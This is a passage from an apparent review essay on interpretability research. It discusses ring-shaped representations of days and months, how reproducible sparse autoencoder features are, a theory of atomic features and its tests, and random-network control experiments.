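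One could also argue for seven features if later layers treat a red triangle as a warning sign and neither its colour nor its shape alone explains how. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) centres its theory on the trade-off between the length of the list and the length of each description. Here, the list of six needs two entries to describe a picture, while the list of nine needs only one. The paper's proof that one efficient list is unique does not cover this case, because it assumes that every combination of features occurs, and nothing here is both red and blue.

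### Rings of days and months

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features in real models by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring, in the right order. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively among 1,000 groups ordered by the two indices. Mistral 7B also had rings for days and months. The researchers found few other interpretable features of this kind, and did not know why.

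They then asked models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has rings but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have a ring without being able to calculate with it.

To test whether the other two models used their rings, the researchers found the plane containing the ring in the activations at the word for the day or month. Within that plane, they moved the activation to the position of a different day or month, and they replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation. In another test on Mistral, they moved the activation to positions throughout the plane, and the model's answer depended on the angle.

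These interventions are good evidence that the plane carries the information about which day it is. They do not show that the models calculate by moving around the ring. They also do not show that positions between two days mean anything, because the models had to answer with one of the seven days wherever the researchers put the activation.

### Fourteen months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The ring is present at the word "August" in every layer. At the end of the question, the model forms the sum by layer 18, but a ring for the answer doesn't reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25.

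If the model works with ordinary sums, those sums should be interchangeable between tasks. The researchers took the part of the activation that holds the sum in "6+8=" and patched it into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Patching from questions about months into additions produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too large. The patched activations also distinguished 9 from 21, although both stand for September. When the model had given the wrong month, 63% of these interventions still produced the right sum.

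The addition itself depends on other rings. The model represents a number by its position on rings with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so 14 and 24 share a point on the ring of period 10. Within layer 18's MLP, the addition depends mostly on 28 neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on additions from 95% to 24%, whereas removing all the layer's other MLP neurons cut it only to 86%. The model therefore uses the month ring to identify the month in the question, but does not find the answer by rotating that ring. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently.

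### Between Monday and Tuesday

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah asked what would distinguish one multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that occur together. He suggested that if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence for a single continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had found something like this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also supported continuity, because distances along curves fitted through activations matched differences in the model's behaviour. (Researchers often call such curves, and the corresponding surfaces, manifolds.)

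Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, then directly tested activations between those for the days of the week, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations of the seven days and moved the activation along it at a constant speed. At layer 2, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days, as it would if the days were seven separate states. Steering at layer 28 gave the smooth changes that earlier work had reported. Few layers remain after layer 28 to turn a gradual change into a jump, so steering at an early layer is the better test.

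Gupta and colleagues found a similar result for clock times. In sentences that named a time and a day, 99.8% of the variation due to the hour lay outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, the hour shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were at least 44° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those caused by the hour. When the model predicted the hour at which a train leaves, moving the day halfway to its neighbour along the ring changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal change along the direction for early and late, outside the ring, changed it by one to two hours.

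Perhaps the space between two days represents uncertainty about which day is meant. To test this, the researchers varied how strongly a sentence favoured one day over another, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentences became less certain, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring and stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. When a sentence favoured neither day, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when it was certain.

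"Monday" therefore comes in degrees, because the distance from the centre varies with confidence, but there is no evidence of a state halfway between Monday and Tuesday. The first of the three questions needs separate answers for a feature's strength and its value.

In text from the web, activations for the seven days of the week formed separate clusters once the researchers subtracted a shift that all seven shared within each passage. They found this shift by replacing the day in each passage with each of the other six, which showed that all seven activations moved together from one passage to the next. Subtracting it reduced the typical scatter among activations for the same day from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius. Before that, the scatter had seemed to fill the gaps between days.

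The clock and web-text results are stronger than the steering result, which relies on the assumption that a model is less sensitive to small changes near activations it normally produces. Gupta and colleagues say this assumption needs more work, and that the names of the days in the model's vocabulary explain part of the pattern. Weekdays are also an unusually favourable case for discreteness because there are only seven of them.

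A quantity such as an average has no such natural steps. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined how activations vary with the mean of a normal distribution. At every layer, linear probes could separate nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. This does not establish that the model treats 325 as halfway between 300 and 350, so this case needs the same tests as the weekdays.

### Counting the directions on a circle

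Suppose that a feature really does take every value round a circle of radius 1, and that someone wants to describe it as a list of directions. The simplest rule is to rebuild each point from the nearest of n evenly spaced directions, multiplied by whichever length fits best. The squared error is then the squared sine of the angle between the point and that direction. Its average is

mean squared error = 1/2 − (n / 4π) sin(2π / n)

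An SAE can instead rebuild each point exactly from its two nearest directions, for any n of 4 or more. However, the two values add up to more than 1, averaging (n / π) tan(π / n) in total, and SAE training penalises larger totals.

| Number of directions | Mean squared error with one direction | Average total with two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 7 | 0.064 | 1.073 |
| 12 | 0.023 | 1.023 |
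| 24 | 0.006 | 1.006 |
| 48 | 0.001 | 1.001 |

No row stands out as giving the true number of features. Each doubling of the number cuts the error to roughly a quarter, with no break in this trend at 7 or 12. As Olah pointed out, each point of such a feature defines a direction with a fixed meaning, but no particular set of these directions is privileged. One can still count the whole circle as one feature, or its two coordinates as two.

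The last column shows why an SAE might keep adding latents for a circle that four can already reconstruct exactly. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, each latent covered its own arc, which they call tiling, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

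Tiling could leave an SAE with too few latents for rare features. In the model that Michaud and colleagues analyse, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, curved features take up most of a large dictionary. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single curved feature took nearly all the rest. A plain circle should not do this at α = 0.5, the value they used, because its loss falls roughly as n^−2 (β ≈ 2). Higher-dimensional surfaces pose a greater risk because covering them takes far more directions.

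Michaud and colleagues left open whether SAEs trained on real networks have this problem. When their artificial points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile, and the loss stopped improving early. This is mildly reassuring for weekdays, because their activations also vary in distance from the centre.

### What SAEs do with curves

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B. They say an SAE captures a curve if the same small group of latents rebuilds every point on it, and the group has no more latents than the number of dimensions the curve needs. An SAE can also shatter the curve, so that different latents rebuild different stretches. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many redundant latents overlap and no small group is enough.

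The experiments tested five types of SAE on concepts represented as curves, such as colours, temperatures, years and days, and measured how much of each curve's variance was explained as latents were added one at a time. The explained variance kept rising well after there were more latents than the curve had dimensions, so the SAEs were diluting the curves across many latents rather than capturing them compactly. Each latent covered only part of a curve, so a researcher who inspected only a latent for Wednesday would have no reason to suspect that it belonged to a ring.

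The latents for years raise the same problem as the coloured shapes. Some were active only for years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. One could therefore describe a century as 100 separate years, as ten last digits and ten decades, or as a single curve.

To recover a curve from an SAE, a researcher must identify which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on colours, days and temperatures. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions did not separate the three concepts. Tracking which latents tend to be active together, or to exclude one another, worked much better. The earlier search by Engels and colleagues was based on similarity of direction, which may be one reason it found so few rings.

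### Rings made of separate words

The statistics of separate words can produce a ring in the activations even without a feature that has a continuous value. Suppose each season's name has an association score, based only on how often pairs of words occur together, of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the neighbouring seasons and 0.1 with the opposite one. Apart from a part common to all four seasons, the strongest patterns in the table of scores are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), in the order spring, summer, autumn, winter. Using these patterns as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which forms a ring.

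*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for word embeddings. If the association between two months depends only on the time between them, the months' main coordinates are the cosine and sine of the time of year, and weaker coordinates oscillate two, three or more times a year. The same pattern appears inside large language models.

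Karkada and colleagues removed all the associations between months from statistics of the English Wikipedia to see whether the ring would disappear. The months still formed a ring because other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal. The result is therefore not evidence against an origin in word statistics. It also doesn't rule out a continuous feature, since a model could use the same statistics to learn a variable for the time of year.

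Prieto and colleagues call the two possibilities presence-coding and value-coding. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "January". A set of these features forms a ring only if the features are correlated and the layer has too few dimensions to keep them separate. When they enlarged the layer in their word network, the months' directions became nearly perpendicular and the ring of months disappeared. A value-coding feature is a number, such as a coordinate on a map, and can produce a shape without any correlation in the inputs.

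Their example of value-coding is a small network that learned the compass directions between pairs of American cities. Linear probes trained on some of the cities predicted the map positions of other cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions for the two coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions reduced it to 22%. It makes more sense to describe this network as having two continuous features than as having one feature for every city.

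Prieto and colleagues suggest comparing a shape with the correlations between its parts. A match would not be decisive, because both kinds of feature could produce one.

Inputs that mention two values at once provide a better test. If the months are only points on a ring in a plane, January and July cancel out, and a text that mentions both looks the same as one that mentions neither. If they are separate features, a decoder can still recover both. In the word network, a linear decoder could recover all twelve months, even though many passages mention several. Twelve readings cannot vary independently in a plane, so the ring in this network is only the most visible part of a higher-dimensional arrangement.

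The number of dimensions also affects the mixture index. Seven sharp points on a circle in a plane have an index of 0.29, because a line can pass through only two of them. If the days differ in six dimensions, a flat surface can pass through six of the seven points, and the index rises to 0.86. "Day of the week" then looks much more like "breed of dog". Engels and colleagues calculated their scores from two-dimensional projections, which cannot reveal this effect.

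Evidence for a continuous value has to come from inputs with intermediate meanings. Their activations should lie between those of the neighbouring values, and moving an activation to that intermediate position at an early layer should produce intermediate behaviour. The weekdays fail both parts. Colour and temperature are more promising, because Bhalla and colleagues found that the model's answers changed smoothly as they moved activations from one value to the next. But nobody knows yet whether the answers would still change smoothly at layer 2, where the smooth changes between weekdays turned into steps.

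## Whether a network has one correct set of features

Making a model safe by listing its features requires a list that does not depend on who makes it. If two equally good lists differ, a researcher who checks every entry on one may miss a danger that appears only on the other. Researchers can look for such differences by training many SAEs on the same network and comparing their dictionaries.

### Training the same SAE twice

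An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Both had 32,768 latents and learned from the same 8 billion tokens, in the same order, at the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The researchers then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

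Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the second SAE was only about 0.1.

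Overlap depends on the type of SAE. The SAEs above were TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latent values for each input and set the rest to zero. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more across seeds. Overlap also rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew, so larger SAEs were not converging on a common set of features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which latents come back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and compared decoder directions alone, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The unstable latents mattered less to the model. When the researchers replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions, leaving out stable latents harmed its predictions much more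 than leaving out four times as many unstable ones. (The unstable latents were active less than half as often, hence the larger number.)

The unstable latents of one SAE also lay in nearly the same lower-dimensional region as those of another, so they were not random directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 features whose directions spread over all 32 dimensions and 20 whose directions lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different pairs of directions can be combined to produce any point in a plane, so training on this data did little to favor the true 20 over other directions in the plane.

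These data had a correct set of features by construction, and the SAEs still disagreed about part of it. Seed instability therefore makes one training run poor evidence of what the correct set contains, but it doesn't show that a network has no correct set.

### Larger dictionaries

SAEs of different sizes also learn different latents. Bricken and colleagues found feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a smaller SAE. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues found that a larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked altogether.

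In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not divide into smaller units). To test completeness, they moved latents between SAEs trained on GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one should reduce the smaller SAE's error if the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacks, and increase the error if it repeats information already there, because the reconstruction then includes that information twice.

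Of the 1,536 latents in one sparse autoencoder (SAE), 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size, and latents of this kind tended to reduce the error. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues tried to decompose such latents with a "meta-SAE". It learned to reconstruct each of another SAE's 49,152 decoder directions from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right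 latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

A small SAE would miss latents whether or not a correct set exists, because a dictionary of 768 entries cannot hold thousands of features. The Einstein example is stronger evidence against a correct set, but it is incomplete. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. A network could also represent Einstein as a separate item whose direction happens to lie near those of related items. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size yields a canonical set and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They remain uncertain whether canonical units exist.

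### Atoms as a postulate

"There is a correct set, but SAEs miss it" is compatible with all these results, and it would be compatible with almost any others. Peng and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form from which they derive predictions about SAEs. They postulate that for every input x, the activation f(x) is exactly

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

The directions a have length 1, the values z are never negative, and at most K of them are nonzero for any input. The M features are the atoms. The dictionary must also be well behaved. For any list v of M numbers with at most 2K nonzero entries,

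length of (v₁a₁ + … + v_M a_M) ≥ γ × length of v

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. This means that no group of up to 2K directions may come close to cancelling out. If two different sets of K atoms could produce the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give such a cancellation, so the condition guarantees that the activation determines the values.

The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) can meet the condition with K = 1, because any two of them point in clearly different directions. They cannot meet it with K = 2, because the first plus the second equals 1.41 times the third, so the activation (1, 1) could mean either that the first two features are present or that only the third is.

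The postulate is hard to refute unless someone also fixes γ. For any finite collection of activations, one can give each activation its own direction and set K to 1. This describes every activation exactly, like the list of twenty pictures of eggs and cubes. It also meets the condition for some γ, as long as no two activations lie along the same line. At γ = 0.5, it fails if any two activations have a cosine similarity above 0.75, which activations from similar texts might well have. Peng and colleagues treat γ as fixed but do not give it a value.

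### When the set is unique

Their first theorem says when the atoms are the only efficient dictionary. It requires the atoms' values to be "rich". Every set of K atoms must occur together in some inputs, and their strengths must vary so much that no finite number of fixed relations, such as "the first is twice the second", covers all the cases. Now take any other well-behaved dictionary that describes every activation exactly. It must be identical to the atoms, apart from the order of its entries, if any one of these is true:

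- It has M entries and uses at most K at a time.
- It uses fewer than K at a time.
- It has fewer than M entries and uses fewer than 2K at a time.

A smaller exact dictionary is therefore possible only if it sometimes needs at least twice as many entries to describe an input. The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries that use K or more entries at a time, so the atoms are unique only among descriptions that use few entries. Other definitions can lead to other atoms. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) also proves a uniqueness result, but it defines atoms with a different inner product.

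Richness is a very strong assumption. A dictionary of 1,000 atoms has about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations of ten, and all of them must occur. Many cannot, because no text is about greyhounds without being about dogs. Strictly speaking, no model that reads texts of limited length can satisfy the condition when K is 2 or more, because it has finitely many possible inputs. Each input's values lie on a line through the origin, so finitely many lines cover them all. The proof only requires the variety to exceed the number of combinations of entries in the rival dictionary, but that is still far more variety than any dataset contains. The theorem does not establish how closely a real network resembles the idealised one it describes.

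### Trees and sidewalks

The predictions come from a second theorem, about dictionaries too small to hold all the atoms. Peng and colleagues motivate it with the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk from a window every day. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree". They would then have to call a tree on its own a "nosidewalk sidewalktree", using two words for the simpler scene. With separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", they could describe every case in at most two words.

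The argument depends on how one limits the number of words. Adding "sidewalktree" to the separate words gains nothing if two words per scene are allowed, but the compound is necessary if only one is allowed. A penalty on the average number of words also favours the compound. If the tree and the sidewalk appear together in 90% of scenes and each appears alone in 5%, the compound reduces the average from 1.9 words to 1. In the same way, a sparsity penalty on an SAE favours a single latent for "red cube" over separate latents for "red" and "cube". The theory avoids this effect by limiting the maximum number rather than the average, and by assuming that the SAE may use exactly K latents at a time.

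Let p be the share of inputs in which an atom is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. The recovery principle concerns SAEs with m latents whose average squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for that size. Such an SAE finds every atom for which

p ≥ C × T(m)

An SAE finds an atom if one of its latents has nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant C does not depend on m or M. For any two atoms, each must sometimes occur without the other, because no SAE could separate two atoms that always occur together. T(m) shrinks as the SAE grows, so a larger SAE should find the common atoms that a smaller one finds, as well as rarer ones.

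In the published proof, however, C exceeds 10⁷⁷ for K = 32, even with the most favourable values for everything else. The theorem therefore guarantees that the SAE finds even one atom only if the combined frequency of all the atoms left out is below 10⁻⁷⁷. Peng and colleagues note that their bound is probably far from tight. They also tested the idea on artificial data with 4,096 known atoms, eight active at a time. In one typical setting, between 94% and 96% of the latents at each SAE size had a counterpart with closely matching values in every larger SAE. So the predictions for real models rest more on these simulations than on the theorem.

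### Broad and narrow atoms

A third theorem covers families in which a broad atom is always active when a narrow one is, like "dog" and "greyhound". Here the directions are no longer unique. For any positive number λ,

z_dog a_dog + z_grey a_grey = (z_dog + λ z_grey) a_dog + z_grey (a_grey − λ a_dog)

Both sides give the same activation with the same number of nonzero values, and each atom is still active on the same inputs. So even under the theory, a hierarchy has one correct set of activity patterns but no single correct set of directions.

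The theorem also suggests why broad latents disappear when an SAE grows. Suppose every text about a pet is about a cat or a dog, and the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with one latent for these atoms learns a mixture that is active on all the texts. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent is active on all pets. With three, it can learn each atom separately, including "pet" again. This requires the strengths of "pet" and "cat" to vary independently. If they were always equal, two latents would reconstruct everything exactly, and a third would not help.

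### Three predictions and their results

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions. Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in all larger ones. SAEs trained on different data should share latents. Large enough SAEs should have latents for both the broad and the narrow features in a hierarchy.

They tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a text into one vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. The limit on active latents rose with size, from 32 to 128. Two latents matched if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows how many latents had a match in an SAE trained with another seed and in every larger SAE.

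| Latents in the SAE | Matched in another seed (Gemini) | Matched at every larger size (Gemini) | Matched at every larger size (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The result for 4,096 latents is striking because a latent counted as persistent only if it had a match in all five larger SAEs. Chance cannot explain these matches, since random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions almost never have a similarity above 0.1. Matching latents by the correlation between their values gave somewhat lower figures at this size, 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. At 32,768 latents, fewer than half persisted, although there were only two larger SAEs to match. This fall is consistent with the theory, because a larger dictionary contains more rare latents, and the theory doesn't predict that they are stable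 yet. The number of persistent latents still rose, from about 3,000 to about 16,000 for Gemini.

For the second prediction, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched from one collection to another. For principal components, the axes of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero. The SAE figures are less impressive than they look because eight of the ten pairs of collections shared at least one dataset. Principal components are also a weak baseline, because when two axes have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate both of them a long way.

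The third test used labels for the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of organisms. For each label, the researchers chose the latent that best identified it in half of the examples and tested that latent on the other half. The average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents for every level of every hierarchy. Some improvement was to be expected, since a larger dictionary offers more latents to choose from. More surprisingly, some broad latents vanished and came back as the dictionary grew, as the next table shows for words beginning with "a". Each figure is the share of words with the given prefix on which the best "a" latent was active.

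| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of these words instead. But when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 latents at a time, like the largest ones, the dip disappeared. The broad latents had apparently disappeared because the limit of 32 was too low, and they returned when the limit rose along with the size. This fits the theoretical warning about choosing the right K, but it is not evidence that increasing size alone restores a lost latent.

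### What could have refuted the theory

The predictions don't specify how many latents count as "many", and the theorem's constant is too large to supply a number. If only 20% of latents had persisted, a defender of the theory could have said that the SAEs were too small or used the wrong K. It would still have been hard to explain away rare latents persisting as often as common ones, or broad latents being missing from the largest SAEs whatever the limit on active latents. Neither happened. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The predictions had a real chance of failing, because earlier work on feature splitting had suggested that latents simply get narrower as SAEs grow.

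A sharper prediction would specify the model, the sizes, the limit on active latents and a percentage before anyone trains the SAEs. The simulations could help set that percentage. When the theory was true and K was right, persistence measured by the latents' values was around 95% in the simulations, compared with 60% and 66% for real embeddings, even though the simulations used a stricter threshold. A wrong K also reduced persistence in the simulations, so the gap needs an explanation but does not refute the theory.

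A rival theory makes most of the same predictions. It holds that there are no atoms and that SAEs simply learn the most common patterns in the texts. A larger SAE would then keep the common patterns and add rarer ones, and SAEs trained on different collections would share the patterns that both collections contain. The theory could also explain agreement between models. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini SAE had a counterpart in the Nemotron SAE with a correlation of at least 0.7, but both SAEs learned from the same texts.

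When a feature is curved, latents can persist across SAEs without being a uniquely correct set. If one SAE covers a circle with eight evenly spaced latents and another with sixteen, each of the eight is at most 11.25° from one of the sixteen, a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. All eight therefore count as persistent, although no set of directions on a circle is privileged. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, a closely related paper, predicts that the stable features will be the atomic ones, but stability alone cannot establish that a feature is atomic.

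The two theories do make different predictions when features usually occur together but sometimes don't. Researchers could assemble texts in which two unrelated topics, such as tennis and volcanoes, appear together 90% of the time. If the atomic theory is right, a large enough SAE with the right K should learn a latent for each topic and none for the combination. If SAEs just learn common patterns, they should learn a latent for the combination.

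### Approximate fits and an exact postulate

The postulate implies that an SAE with M latents, K of them active, could in principle rebuild the embeddings with zero error, but none of the three tests measures this error. In the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2, which used about 40 latents at a time, the squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, and the last doubling removed only 0.07. No amount of remaining error will refute the postulate until someone sets upper limits on K and M, because the true K may be larger than 40 and M may be in the millions.

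The case for uniqueness is also weaker when descriptions are approximate. The first theorem applies only to dictionaries that describe every activation exactly, so it does not limit how many different ones could describe them to within, say, 10%. The recovery principle allows for errors by the SAE, but it still requires that the atoms can describe the activations exactly. In practice, SAEs with different latents can fit about equally well, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible latents.

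Gerasimov and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence on this point. They pooled the latents of several GPT-2 SAEs, built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE of the same size, so a much more reproducible dictionary need not be worse. However, the training made some of its latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions also help with reconstruction.

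### Stable latents and use

The network may not use even a perfectly stable latent, because every SAE, whatever its seed or size, should find any strong pattern left over from earlier processing. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings that are the models' final outputs, so there are no later layers that could use them. They suggest testing the theory next on the residual streams of language models, which later layers can use.

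Leaving out stable latents did damage in GPT-2, which suggests that, on average, the model uses stable latents more than unstable ones. The experiment removed latents in groups, so it doesn't show that the model uses any particular one.

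## Control experiments for claims about features

Gerasimov and colleagues could conclude that stable latents mattered more in GPT-2 only because they had also removed unstable ones. Removing almost anything from an activation does some damage, so the damage from removing stable latents would have meant little by itself. Similarly, to interpret any score that supports a claim about a feature, a researcher needs to know what the score would be if the claim were false.

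A null model, which provides a baseline for comparison, is a version of the system in which the claim is false by construction and everything else stays as similar as possible. Suppose a probe trained on a language model's activations correctly classifies 80% of film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, where guessing would get 50%. If the same kind of probe gets 78% right on a copy of the model with random weights, hardly any of the first probe's success depends on what the model learned.

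*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher builds B null models, applies the whole method to each of them, and calculates

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real system) / (B + 1)

If the null hypothesis is true, p is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. Twenty null models are enough for p to fall below 0.05, because p is 1/21 (about 0.048) if the real system outscores them all.

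### What to randomise

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a high control score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Architecture, inputs and method | The score comes from the inputs or the method, not from what the network learned |
| The dictionary's directions | The trained network | The score doesn't depend on having learned the right directions |
| The labels | Activations and probe | The probe can fit almost anything, or test data has leaked into training |
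| The direction of an intervention | The network and the size of the change | Any change of that size has a similar effect |

These controls can't replace one another. SAEs can find latents that look interpretable even in a network with random weights, and comparing with a random dictionary on the trained network would not reveal this. To test claims about neurons, a researcher can also rotate a layer's activations at random. The rotation preserves everything a linear probe can read but mixes the neurons together, so an account of what single neurons mean should do worse afterwards. Lan and colleagues list failing to run checks with random models, scrambled labels or shuffled weights among the field's common pitfalls.

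### Random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for their number, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a harder version of the same problem. Its experiments compared probes on trained language models with probes on 100 randomised copies. On BERT, an early language model from Google, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

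A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. This time the random copies kept the trained token embeddings and randomized only the later weights. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while trained layers kept it slightly above 0.45. The last layers of the trained network therefore clearly outperformed the control, but most of the geographical information was already in the embeddings.

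If a probe for a property does no better on a trained network than on a random one, this counts against the claim that training built the representation. It doesn't refute the claim that a layer linearly represents the property, because words such as "wonderful" carry information about a review that can survive random processing. Researchers often move from claiming that a representation exists to claiming that training built it, without noticing the change. When they use a random network as the null model, they have to specify which claim they mean.

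### Frozen dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. They built three controls:

- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions keep their random starting values throughout training.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
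- In the frozen encoder, the vectors that determine which inputs activate each latent keep their random starting values.

These controls nearly match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

For the interpretability score, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate it. Half of them do, so random guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing measures how well one or a few latents predict a named property, such as a person's profession. Causal editing swaps some latent values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French.

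No single control produced all three headline figures. The next table gives results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at a time.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
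| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

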